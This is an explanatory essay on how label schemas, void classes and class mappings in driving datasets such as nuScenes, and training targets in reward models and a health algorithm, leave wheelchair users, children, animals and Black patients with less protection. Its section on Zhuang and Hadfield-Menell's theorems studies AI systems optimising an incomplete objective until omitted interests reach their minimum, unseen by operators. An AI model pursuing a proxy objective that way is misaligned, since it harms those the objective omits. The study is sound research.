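# How Label Schemas Decide Whose Welfare an AI System Protects

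## What is a label schema, and how can it leave someone out?

A label schema is the list of categories that people may use when they sort data for a machine learning system, along with the definitions of those categories and the rules for turning them into the classes on which engineers train and test the system. Many AI systems depend on such lists because they learn by supervised learning, in which people supply examples with the right answers, called labels, and a program adjusts a model until its outputs agree with them. For a self-driving car, the labels are mostly boxes around road users, each with a category name such as "pedestrian" or "car". In the safety training of a language model, they are judgements about text, such as which of two answers is less harmful.

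Someone has to write the list of categories, and no list covers everything. A person or animal the categories leave out can get little or no weight in what the system learns, even if nobody intended that.

### From a street to a trained model

Suppose an adult is pushing a baby in a stroller across a city pedestrian crossing, with a child walking alongside. A wheelchair user comes the other way, and a loose dog trots behind. A car with cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) drives up and records all five. At this point the recording holds only colours and distances. People have to process it in several more stages before a model can learn from it, and they can leave someone out at each stage.

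The driving dataset nuScenes is a good example because its makers documented most of these stages. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes the collection stage, in which cars from the company nuTonomy recorded streets in Boston and Singapore and the team then picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each by hand. The team looked for busy junctions, risky manoeuvres and rare things such as ambulances and animals, so a dog at a crossing was more likely than usual to be included. Collectors can also remove people from the data, and a label schema cannot bring them back. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026), which presents a set of wheelchair photographs for use in automated vehicles, reports that quality control removed 274 candidate images from the web, 116 of them because they showed children.

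The nuScenes label schema has 23 categories, including adult, child, wheelchair, stroller and animal, so it has a category for everyone at the crossing. An agreed list also keeps annotators consistent. In the concept paper for its OpenLABEL annotation format, ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, points out that one annotator may write "Person" where another writes "Pedestrian" if the labelling tool doesn't limit which labels they can use. A training program would treat those as two unrelated classes.

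Annotators also need an annotation guideline, the written instructions on what to label, how, and what to skip. In nuScenes, an object gets a box only if at least one lidar or radar point falls on it. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a look back by members of the original team, explains that boxes without any points probably belonged to hidden or distant objects. The rule is sensible, but it means that a dog in plain view of the camera gets no box if no lidar or radar point falls on it. Engineers call the finished annotations "ground truth", which suggests that they were there all along, although annotators make them.

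Models rarely train on the same categories that annotators use. A class mapping first turns the annotators' categories into a smaller set. For this dataset, the nuScenes team merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, according to the supplement to the conference version, *nuScenes* (2020). That left 10 classes for the detection task, none of them for animals, although the team had looked for scenes with animals.

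### How a detector learns, and how engineers score it

A detector is a model that takes in an image or a lidar scan and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. During training, a program compares this output with the labels and computes the loss, a number that grows the more they disagree. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

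One common loss for the class scores depends on p, the detector's score, between 0 and 1, for "pedestrian" at some spot. If a pedestrian is labeled there, the loss is −log(p), which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. If nothing is labeled there, the loss is −log(1 − p), which is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.1 when p is 0.1. So if annotators boxed the adult and overlooked the wheelchair user, a detector that confidently reports both has a higher loss than one that reports only the adult. Engineers call everything outside the annotated boxes "background", and the detector learns to report nothing there.

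The same problem occurs outside road images. *Efficient Brood Cell Detection in Layer Trap Nests for Bees and Wasps* (2026) uses nest images in which some cells have no label. When the detector, a model from the widely used YOLO family, finds one of these cells, the loss counts it as a false detection. Each such error trains the detector a little more to ignore cells. To prevent this, the program masks some predictions in unlabelled areas, leaving them out of the loss if the detector's score passes a threshold derived from its scores on labelled objects.

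Testing depends on labels just as heavily. *LFA* (2026), a paper on catching a detector's failures while the car is driving, uses a typical matching rule. The rule pairs each detection with the annotated box of the same class that it overlaps most, provided that the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover together. An annotated object with no matching detection counts as a miss, and the miss rate is the share of annotated objects of a given kind that the detector misses. Because only annotated objects are counted, overlooking a baby whom nobody annotated does not raise the detector's miss rate.

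The other standard measure is average precision (AP), which combines recall, the share of annotated objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that match an annotation. Accepting less confident detections usually raises recall and lowers precision. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026), which presents a dataset of people with mobility aids, defines AP as the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. On the usual scale, a perfect detector gets 100. The nuScenes benchmark computes AP separately for each of its 10 classes and then takes the mean. Traffic cones are one of these classes, so they count for as much in the mean as all pedestrians together. Wheelchair users have no class in the benchmark, so finding them does not raise the score.

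### How a reward model learns

A reward model scores the outputs of another model, usually a chatbot. Suppose someone who lives by the crossing asks a chatbot how to keep the loose dog away. One answer suggests talking to the owner, and another suggests leaving out bait that would make the dog ill. A human rater, or an AI system standing in for one, marks the better answer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and its training loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. With the usual formula, −log(1/(1 + e^(−d))), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, the loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when d is 2. Once the reward model ranks answers much as the raters did, engineers train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

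The harm taxonomy, the list of harms raters work from, plays the same role here as the road-user categories. If it covers only harm to people and property, a rater who follows it closely has no grounds for marking down the bait answer and may choose whichever answer looks more practical.

An omission probably matters more in a detector than in a reward model. A detector's training pushes it towards reporting nothing where an unlabelled dog stands. A reward model whose raters never considered the dog gets no consistent push either way, so the omission leaves the outcome largely to chance. The model may still give the bait a low score, because engineers usually build reward models from language models already trained on a great deal of ordinary writing, including writing about cruelty to animals.

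### What "protects" means

Neither model needs a concept of welfare. A detector is trained on boxes and numbers, with no term for pain or injury. An entity therefore "matters" to such a system only in the sense that missing or harming it changes the training loss, the test score, or the action the system plans. The system "protects" the entity to the extent that these changes make the system better at finding it and avoiding harm to it. This definition doesn't cover moral worth or what the engineers wanted. A car may still avoid hitting something its detector has no class for, since the car may also have a general rule to stop for anything solid in its path.

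Planned action is the closest of these measures to what a person on the crossing would care about, and the nuScenes benchmark has included a version of it since 2020. As Fong and colleagues describe it, the Planning KL-Divergence compares what a route planner would do given the detector's output with what it would do given the human labels. A value of 0 means that the detector's errors make no difference to the plan. This improves on counting boxes, because missing someone in front of the bumper changes the plan a good deal, while missing someone far off on the pavement may barely change it. But the measure still treats the labels as correct. If they leave out the dog, the planner using them plans as though no dog were there, so a detector that also misses the dog is not penalized for it.

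### Four ways of being left out

The dog is worst off when the schema has no category for it. *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset recorded from an e-scooter and a bicycle, has five classes: pedestrian, cyclist, e-scooterist, stationary bicycle and stationary e-scooter. An annotator who sees the dog has no class to assign it. This is an ontology-level omission, meaning that the schema cannot represent the entity at all, so more careful annotation would not help.

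The child's category may be merged into a broader one. In nuScenes, annotators label children separately, but the class mapping combines children, adults, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian". Missing a child still raises the loss and lowers the score, but engineers can't tell from the benchmark's results whether their detector misses children more often than adults. Merging is the mildest of the four ways a schema can leave someone out. It can even help, because a class with few examples is hard to learn, and what the detector learns about adults helps it detect children in the same class.

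nuScenes goes further with the wheelchair user and the baby. Annotators box wheelchairs and strollers, but the class mapping then makes both categories void, so their examples drop out of training, scoring or both. The effect depends on how engineers exclude them. If they delete the box and leave the image as it is, the wheelchair user becomes background, and detecting a pedestrian there counts as a false positive. If they remove the whole region instead, the detector learns nothing about it, which is better than learning that it is empty. The nuScenes team did this with bicycle racks, where the bicycles had no individual boxes. It filtered out the lidar points inside the racks when training its lidar detector, and the scoring ignores racks.

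Finally, an individual may go unlabelled even when their category exists and survives the mapping, for example if a stroller half hides a child and the annotator moves on. To see how often this happens, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues re-annotated four widely used datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026). In the validation images of Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes, their expert reviewers found that the original annotations lacked 11.1% of the visible objects. That figure covers eight classes, including vehicles, and many of the missing objects across the four datasets were small, so it does not mean that one in nine pedestrians at a crossing goes unlabelled.

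A group can also have its own category and still be missing from the data. Liu and colleagues divide wheelchair users unusually finely, with separate categories for a person alone in a wheelchair, a person being pushed and the person pushing. But the people in their images were graduate students acting the parts, and none of them uses a mobility aid.

### Residual categories and unnoticed choices

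The idea that such lists carry moral choices is older than modern AI. It owes much to *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of how institutions classify diseases, nursing work and, under apartheid, race. The book describes a classification system as a set of boxes that people put things into to get some kind of work done. Ideally, the boxes follow consistent principles, never overlap and have room for everything, but Bowker and Star found no working system that met all these conditions. Things that fit nowhere go into a residual category, such as "other", "none of the above" or "not elsewhere classified".

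*Sorting Things Out* argues that every category favours some point of view and silences another. Since nobody can avoid this, the book calls it an ethical choice that is "not bad, but dangerous", because classifications "give advantage or they give suffering" to those they sort. The danger grows as categories become part of forms, software and office routine, because people stop seeing them as choices and no longer notice the decision about whom to leave out, even though its effects continue.

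*Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) describes how the standard classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand puts jobs with too few holders under "not elsewhere classified". Star observes that, by this rule, the Prime Minister belongs there. The nuScenes threshold of 10,000 annotations is the same type of rule and has the same weakness, because how often something appears is a poor guide to how much is at stake when it does. The threshold had a practical reason, since some categories had only a handful of annotations, and Star sees no simple solution to the problem.

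Critics of machine learning datasets have made similar arguments. *Large image datasets* (2020) argues that declaring a taxonomy brings some things into existence and makes others invisible, and gives binary gender labels as an example. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) points out that "classification" means both a social practice of sorting people and a routine computing task, which may partly explain why engineers can do the task without thinking about the practice.

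This argument rests on cases, most of them about records that people keep and read. They give a reason to look for the same pattern in trained models, but that work still has to be done. The problem is worse in detectors than on paper forms, because detectors treat whatever has no label as background. When a clerk ticks "other", someone can later count those entries and ask who they were. In a dataset without an animal class, a dog and the tarmac under it have the same training target, so nobody can find out from the labels how many dogs there were.

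## How does a missing label become missing protection?

Training adjusts a detector in many small steps, and a missing label can affect every step in which the unlabelled person or animal appears. When a road user has no class of their own, engineers can label them with the nearest class, mask the region so that it doesn't affect training, or leave it as background. The arithmetic of a single step is enough to compare these options.

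### One training step

A common type of detector computes a raw score z for each class at every spot it examines, with background as one of the classes. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class k is

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j),

where the sum runs over all classes. The label supplies a target y, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log(p_c), where c is the right class. In terms of the raw scores, this equals log(Σ e^(z_j)) − z_c.

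The gradient is the rate at which the loss grows as a raw score rises. Differentiating the last expression gives a gradient of p_k − y_k on the score of class k. Each training step lowers scores with positive gradients and raises scores with negative ones. Detectors that score each class separately with a yes-or-no loss have the same gradient.

Suppose a detector gives a wheelchair user a 0.7 probability of being a pedestrian, 0.1 of being a car and 0.2 of being background. The table shows the result of each treatment. The last column assumes that every raw score moves by exactly the size of its gradient.

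| Treatment of the wheelchair user | Gradient on the pedestrian score | Pedestrian probability after one step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as a pedestrian | −0.3 | 0.79 |
| Masked as void | 0 | 0.70 |
| Left as background | +0.7 | 0.39 |

Real steps are much smaller and change parameters that also affect the scores at many other spots, but they push in the same directions.

A missing label also pushes the detector towards background most strongly when the detector correctly gives "pedestrian" a high probability. At a probability of 0.95, a pedestrian label produces a gradient of only −0.05, while a background target produces +0.95. At that probability, one unlabelled wheelchair user cancels the effect of 19 similar labelled ones.

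### When only some of them lack labels

Suppose annotators labelled a share q of a group of people as pedestrians and overlooked the rest. If the detector can't tell the two sets apart, it gives everyone in the group the same probability p of being a pedestrian. The average gradient is then q(p − 1) + (1 − q)p, which simplifies to p − q. This is zero when p equals q, so training moves the detector's probability towards the share of the group that was labelled.

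Scattered omissions do limited damage. If the 11.1% of objects without labels in Cityscapes were spread evenly, the detector's probabilities would settle near 0.89, and a car that acts on anything above 0.5 would still react. Omissions are more dangerous when they are concentrated in a group the detector can recognise. If annotators skipped 60% of half-hidden children, the probability for them would settle near 0.4, below the cut-off, while the probability for adults in the open stayed high.

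The same reasoning applies to a group with no labels at all. nuScenes has 503 wheelchair boxes, and 220,194 boxes in the four categories that become "pedestrian". If a detector couldn't distinguish wheelchair users from other pedestrians, it would treat them all as one group, 99.8% of it labeled, and would detect wheelchair users almost perfectly. A detector that could distinguish them perfectly would learn to report every wheelchair user as background. Real detectors must lie somewhere in between, and how close a particular one is to the second case has to be measured. A more capable detector isn't automatically safer, because it can also learn more precisely which people its labels leave out.

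Engineers can try to limit this damage with a rule like the one for bee and wasp nests, which masks high-scoring predictions in unlabelled areas. With a threshold of 0.5, the wheelchair user's score of 0.7 gets a gradient of 0 instead of +0.7. A score of 0.3 still gets a gradient of +0.3, so training lowers it further. The rule suits nests because most brood cells have labels, so the detector soon gives the unlabelled ones high scores too. It helps much less with a dog in a dataset that has no animal labels, because nothing in training raises the dog's score above the threshold.

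The rule also masks real errors, such as when the detector confidently mistakes a lamp post for a pedestrian, so the detector goes on making them. The program cannot distinguish these errors from correct detections of people the annotators overlooked, because both are high scores in places without a label.

### What public training code does with void classes

The code determines whether a void class is masked or treated as background. MMDetection3D, a free library from the open-source project OpenMMLab for training 3D detectors, is a useful place to check because it has built-in support for nuScenes.

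OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet3d.datasets.nuscenes_dataset* maps 14 of the 23 nuScenes categories to the ten benchmark classes. The other nine, which include wheelchair, stroller, personal mobility and animal, have no entry. When the program loads a box from one of these nine, it labels the box −1. According to MMDetection3D's *NuScenes Dataset*, a guide to using the library with this data, −1 means "ignore", which suggests that the label works as a mask.

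The guide's typical training recipe for lidar detectors includes a step called ObjectNameFilter, as does its basic recipe for detectors that combine several cameras into a view from above. In MMDetection3D's published code, this step keeps the boxes whose labels belong to the chosen classes and deletes the others. It doesn't change the lidar points or the image, and it doesn't mark the region to be left out of the loss. The wheelchair user is still in the scan, but without the box, the detector's target there is background and the gradient is +0.7.

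A real mask would take little extra work. The same file has another step that deletes lidar points close to a box. A version that deleted the points inside void boxes would remove the wheelchair user from the scan. The nuScenes team treated bicycle racks this way, but the supplement to *nuScenes* mentions no such filter for wheelchairs, strollers or animals.

Filters can also remove boxes for reasons unrelated to their category. By default, the OpenMMLab code drops every box that contains no lidar points, even if radar detected the object. For one of its camera baselines, the nuScenes team removed annotations of objects that were less than 40% visible. Both filters are practical because a detector learns little from an object it can hardly sense. But unless the object's region is masked, training treats a child whose legs show below a stroller as background.

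Cityscapes, whose annotators labelled every pixel instead of drawing boxes, shows that masking can be routine. Cordts, Omran and colleagues, in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, describe a void class called "dynamic" for movable things that fit nowhere else, such as rubbish bins, luggage, buggies and animals. When they trained their baseline, they ignored void pixels "such that they do not induce any gradient", so a dog in these images doesn't train the model to classify dogs as road.

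Masking a dog's pixels during training is useful because it avoids teaching the model the wrong class for them, but only a label can teach the model to recognise dogs. When a dog appears on the street, a model trained with masking must still assign its pixels to one of 19 classes, and nothing in training determines which. A car would probably brake if the model chose "person", but not if it chose "road".

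### Whether finding them costs points

Void classes also affect a detector's score. nuScenes counts a detection as correct if it lies close enough to an annotated box of the same class, and averages the results over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A wheelchair user whose category is void has no box in any scored class, so a detector that correctly reports a person there gets credit only if the detection matches another person's box.

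If a helper is pushing the wheelchair, the detection of the wheelchair user may well fall within 2 metres of the helper's box and count as having found the helper. When the detector then reports the helper too, that detection has no box left to match. Argoverse, a driving benchmark that also matches by distance, counts such duplicates as false positives.

If a detector reports a wheelchair user travelling alone, that detection probably counts as a false positive. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet3d.core.evaluation.lyft_eval*, which scores detectors on a driving dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, skips annotations that have no detection name when it loads the correct answers, so anything the detector reports at those places has nothing to match. The nuScenes benchmark very likely works the same way, since bicycle racks are the only exemption its supplement mentions.

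A perfect detector that reported all 220,194 pedestrian boxes and all 503 wheelchair boxes as pedestrians would lose only 0.2 points of precision, scoring 99.8% instead of 100%. No engineering team would drop wheelchair users for so small a gain, but a team also wouldn't notice from that score that training had already dropped them.

### How merging hides a failure

When children are merged into "pedestrian" in nuScenes, a detector is still trained to detect them, but it is hard to tell whether it works for them. The data card *NuScenes Dataset* gives the number of boxes in each original category, so readers can easily calculate how much each category can affect the merged class.

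| Original category | Boxes | Points of pedestrian recall lost if the detector misses all of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 208,240 | 94.6 |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | 4.2 |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.9 |
| Police officer | 727 | 0.3 |

A detector that missed every child in the dataset would lose at most 0.9 points of recall. An engineer who saw that drop between two versions could reasonably attribute it to chance, since training the same detector twice rarely gives identical scores.

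Recall for the merged "pedestrian" class can rise even when a detector stops finding children. Suppose a new version finds one more adult box in every hundred than the old one did, which adds about 2,082 correct detections. If the old version found every child and the new version finds none, it loses 2,066. Recall still goes up slightly, so a team that selects models by this score adopts the new version.

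These are counts of boxes, and the same child can appear in many of them. The nuScenes team annotated two frames per second, so a child who stays in view for a whole 20-second scene accounts for about 40 boxes. All 2,066 child boxes could come from just over 50 appearances. Even a team that split its results by age would have only a small sample of children, especially in the data reserved for testing.

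A separate class can make a detector's failures much easier to notice. Bicycles have their own class in the nuScenes benchmark, and PointPillars, the lidar detector that the nuScenes team trained as a baseline, had an AP of 1.1 on it, against 59.7 for pedestrians. The team investigated this low score. When it counted only boxes on roads and pavements, the AP for bicycles rose to 30, and the team concluded that many of the other bicycles were probably parked and half hidden. If the class mapping had merged bicycles (11,859 boxes) with cars (493,322 boxes), missing every bicycle would have lowered the merged class's recall by only 2.3 points, and the team might not have investigated.

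### A test set with the same gap

Engineers normally check for training faults by scoring the finished detector on data they kept out of training. This reveals many faults, such as a detector that has memorised its training images, but it misses omissions in the label schema because the test data was labelled with the same schema as the training data.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 annotated pedestrians and 20 wheelchair users whose category is void. Detector A finds 900 of the pedestrians and all 20 wheelchair users. Detector B finds the same 900 pedestrians but no wheelchair users. Neither reports anything else. Both have 90% recall because wheelchair users aren't counted. If the scoring treats detections of void objects as false positives, A has 97.8% precision and B has 100%, so the test ranks B higher even though it is the more dangerous detector.

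With ten times as many test images, the engineers would know the same two numbers more precisely, but B would still come out ahead. Rechecking the labels with the same list of classes wouldn't help either.

The gap is easier to find when a label was dropped after annotation than when annotators never had it. The nuScenes class mapping leaves out wheelchair users, but the team published its original annotations, so anyone can count how many of the wheelchair boxes a detector finds. If the ontology never included a category, there are no annotations to check, so someone has to suspect that the category is missing and then go through the images again with a new list of labels.

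### Systems that optimise a goal

A detector only reports what is there. Other systems choose actions to maximize an objective, and they can harm whatever the objective leaves out, even if no label marked it as background. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes the general argument and proves when optimizing an incomplete objective must lead to a bad outcome.

The model describes the world by L attributes. A utility function U measures how good a state of the world is for people, and it rises with every attribute. A constraint C limits which states are possible, so that beyond some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A machine is given a simpler objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and it keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as possible.

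This example uses the same kind of constraint as one in the paper. Let x be the punctuality of a delivery van and y the room it leaves around stray dogs. Utility is x + y, subject to x² + y² ≤ 100, and neither value can be negative. The van starts at x = 6 and y = 8, with a utility of 14. Its planner's only objective is punctuality, because nobody gave dogs a label.

At first this does no harm. As x rises and y falls, utility climbs to 14.1, where both are about 7.1. Utility then falls to 14 at x = 8 and y = 6, and to 12.4 at x = 9.6 and y = 2.8. The planner stops at x = 10 and y = 0, where utility is 10. It gives up all the room around dogs because doing so improves punctuality, not because its objective penalizes dogs.

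Under the paper's first theorem, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value if the machine's objective rises with each attribute it includes and the world settles into a final state. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its lowest value, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an included one, so the state would not be final.

How bad the final state is depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall. The second theorem assumes that, for any level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level all lie within a bounded region. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, for any level of utility, however low, fully optimising an incomplete objective ends at or below that level if an omitted attribute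 can fall low enough. This is true whichever attributes the designers included. The converse also holds. Without the bounded region, there is always some incomplete objective that avoids the guaranteed loss.

If the limit in the example is changed to e^x + e^y ≤ 2, the best possible state is x = 0 and y = 0, with a utility of 0. However far y falls, x cannot exceed 0.69, so each further cut the planner makes to y raises x by less. Utility ends at about −4.3 if the floor for y is −5, and at about −9.3 if the floor is −10.

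Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their result with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they build the objective from the first two, which are easier to measure. Overall utility rises for a while and then falls below where it began. Choosing any other pair of attributes leads to the same result.

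### When omitted interests survive

The theorems assume that the objective never changes, that the optimisation never stops early, and that the machine can always trade an omitted attribute for an included one. These are strong assumptions, and if one of them fails, the omitted interest may not be harmed.

Stopping early is the simplest case. The delivery van did slightly better than at the start until x passed 8. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this using sensitivity, the utility that an attribute adds per unit of the limited resource it uses. At the start, punctuality has a sensitivity of 0.083 and room for dogs has 0.063, so shifting some of the resource from dogs to punctuality raises utility. The two sensitivities become equal when x reaches 7.1, and beyond that point each further gain in punctuality loses more utility than it adds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if people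 keep updating the objective to include the most sensitive attributes, and the machine moves slowly and wastes nothing, each round raises utility until the highest sensitivities are equal.

That result depends on people who can observe the omitted attribute. If the van's operators monitor it through reports based on the same labels, the reports won't mention dogs, and the operators will have no reason to update anything.

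Another remedy in the paper is to hold every omitted attribute constant while the machine improves the rest, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. In the example, this protects the dogs completely, but it also stops the van from becoming more punctual, because the van was already at the limit. The paper acknowledges that the remedy is also hard to apply in practice, because the machine has to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. If engineers could list them all, they could have put them in the objective.

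Interests left out of the labels are also protected when they depend on the same things as included ones. A van that slows down near crossings to protect pedestrians also protects the dog beside them, and the planner can't give up the dog's safety without giving up theirs. A rule to stop for any solid object similarly protects road users that have no label. Such indirect protection may be the main kind they have today, and it explains why a missing class needn't lead to a collision.

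Few real vehicles match the model closely. Engineers revise the planning software, fixed safety rules limit what it may do, and it does not optimise indefinitely. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect pressure against whatever an objective omits, but they do not show how strong that pressure is in any particular car.

### A health algorithm with the wrong target

The problem also occurs in machines that don't plan. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares AI designers to people who draft contracts and can't write down everything they want. It treats unfairness in machine learning as another case of a system pursuing something other than people's true welfare. The best-documented example comes from American health care, where researchers could examine a working algorithm, its training target, and what later happened to the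 patients.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that helps health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, because insurance records contain costs and have no entry for "need".

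Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital with their medical records. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

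The gap came from the algorithm's target, which was cost; race was not an input. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated Black patients' needs. To explain the lower costs, the researchers point to poorer access to care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

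Testing the algorithm against its own target would not have revealed this bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The bias appeared only when the researchers examined diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory results, none of which were part of the target. Similarly, scoring detectors only on a driving dataset's own classes does not show how well they detect anything outside those classes.

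The strongest evidence that the target caused the problem comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed little else. They trained three new predictors in the same way on the hospital's data, each with a different target, and looked at the top 3% of patients by each score.

| Training target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
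| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The predictor trained on total costs still found many sick people. The 3% of people it ranked highest had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, because sick people usually cost more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out this protection by correlation, which worked fairly well on average but was weakest for the group whose costs reflected their illnesses least. The average doesn't show that group's results separately, much as the merged pedestrian class doesn't show results for children.

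Doctors, who made the final decisions for most patients, corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The case differs from a missing class in that every patient was in the data, but the target omitted a fact about them. The study also measured who would qualify for help, not how much healthier anyone became as a result. A count of chronic conditions is imperfect too, since patients with poor access to doctors may have undiagnosed illnesses.

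The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers then worked with the company on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training method. The excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

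## Which people and animals do driving datasets leave out?

Each public driving dataset has its own list of classes, so the people and animals left out vary. A wheelchair user is a "rider" in one dataset, is not scored in another and has a separate class in a third. The table below compares five kinds of road user in nuScenes, Cityscapes, KITTI, the Waymo Open Dataset and Argoverse 2. KITTI, from 2012, was the first large driving dataset to combine camera and lidar recordings with 3D boxes, and it scores detectors on cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The robotaxi company Waymo lists its dataset's classes on the dataset website, and Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* defines the 26 classes of Argoverse 2.

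| | nuScenes | Cityscapes | Waymo Open Dataset | Argoverse 2 | KITTI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheelchair user | Own category, void | "Rider" | No class of their own | Own class for the chair | No class of their own |
| Child | Own category, merged into "pedestrian" | "Person" | No class of their own | "Pedestrian" | No class of their own |
| Stroller | Own category, void | "Dynamic", void | No class of its own | Own class | No class of its own |
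| Scooter user | "Personal mobility", void | "Rider" | No class of their own | "Wheeled rider" | No class of their own |
| Animal | Own category, void | "Dynamic", void | No boxes, but pixel labels in some images | Own class for dogs only | No class of its own |

People without a class of their own may still be boxed under another one. For example, annotators for Waymo or KITTI may well box a wheelchair user as a pedestrian, depending on their instructions. But none of the boxed classes fits an animal.

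In one of Waymo's public datasets, annotators drew boxes around vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. "Ground animal" and "bird" appear only in a separate set of labels, which assigns a class to every pixel in 100,000 camera images, about 5% of the total. A model trained on this dataset drew the boxes for a larger one, which Waymo publishes for research on predicting how road users move. The model used only three classes, so a dog that had no box in the first dataset is unlikely to get a correct one in the second. Waymo warns that the released data is "not reflective of the full capabilities of our systems", and its cars may well recognise animals.

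Argoverse 2 is the only one of the five that scores detectors on finding an animal. Its "dog" class covers any member of the canine family, including coyotes, but cats and deer have no class. Cityscapes puts a police horse in the void class, along with luggage and rubbish bins, while the officer riding it belongs to the scored "rider" class.

### Pedestrian, rider or vehicle?

The designers of these lists classify wheelchair users differently. nuScenes puts them in a pedestrian subcategory, "human.pedestrian.wheelchair". Cordts and colleagues sorted the people in Cityscapes by how they move. A "person" is anyone who "would primarily rely on their legs to move if necessary". A "rider" is anyone who relies on a device, which groups wheelchair users with cyclists, motorcyclists, people on horseback and drivers of convertibles. Babies count as persons, even though those in buggies also rely on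 a device.

Unlike nuScenes, Cityscapes includes wheelchair users when training and scoring models, but it puts them in the "rider" class, which was difficult for models. The best model in the original tests scored 55.0% for "rider" and 78.9% for "person". The score is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators assigned to a class, divided by the number that either assigned to it. Most riders are probably cyclists, so the "rider" score is weak evidence of how well the model recognises wheelchair users. The model probably labelled some riders "person", which is a much less serious error than labelling them "road".

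Argoverse 2 has a class for the wheelchair itself, which includes powered chairs and slow seated scooters not meant for the road. Its definitions leave unclear whether the occupant is a "wheeled rider", which means someone riding or being carried by a wheeled device, or a "pedestrian", which includes people who are sitting.

The standards body ASAM is moving wheelchair users from the pedestrian group to the vehicle group in OpenSCENARIO, its format for describing traffic scenes in the simulators where engineers test driving software. Up to version 1.3, the pedestrian categories were "pedestrian", "wheelchair" and "animal". In *Enumeration PedestrianCategory*, part of the release candidate for version 1.4, ASAM deprecates "wheelchair", which means that it discourages use of the category and may remove it later. It recommends using a vehicle of the category "wheelchair" instead. The change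 may suit simulation, since a wheelchair rolls and steers. But animals stay in the pedestrian group, so an engineer who tests software against every pedestrian category that isn't deprecated will include animals but miss wheelchair users.

Companies that buy labels can also start from a supplier's ready-made list of classes. Scale AI, which annotated nuScenes, describes a class called "Pedestrian with Object" in its *Private Docs Introduction*. The class covers wheelchair users, people pushing strollers, and people holding a baby or a sign, with one box around both the person and the object. As with the merged pedestrian class in nuScenes, a detector trained on this class learns to find wheelchair users, but its score for the whole class won't show how well it finds them.

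### The 10,000-annotation rule

The rule in the supplement to *nuScenes* was to merge similar classes and remove those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. The box counts in the data card *NuScenes Dataset* show the result.

| Category | Boxes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal mobility | 395 | Void |
| Wheelchair | 503 | Void |
| Police car | 638 | Void |
| Police officer | 727 | Merged into "pedestrian" |
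| Animal | 787 | Void |
| Stroller | 1,072 | Void |
| Articulated bus | 1,820 | Merged into "bus" |
| Child | 2,066 | Merged into "pedestrian" |
| Pushable or pullable object | 24,605 | Void |

This list depends on which categories the team considered similar, as well as on how rare they were, because the team kept rare categories that it merged with common ones. Strollers have more boxes than police officers, but the team dropped strollers and kept police officers.

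In the team's own naming scheme, the labels for wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices begin with "human.pedestrian", as do those for adults, children and police officers, so merging them all into one class was an obvious option. That class would have had 222,164 boxes, with 0.9% coming from the three void categories.

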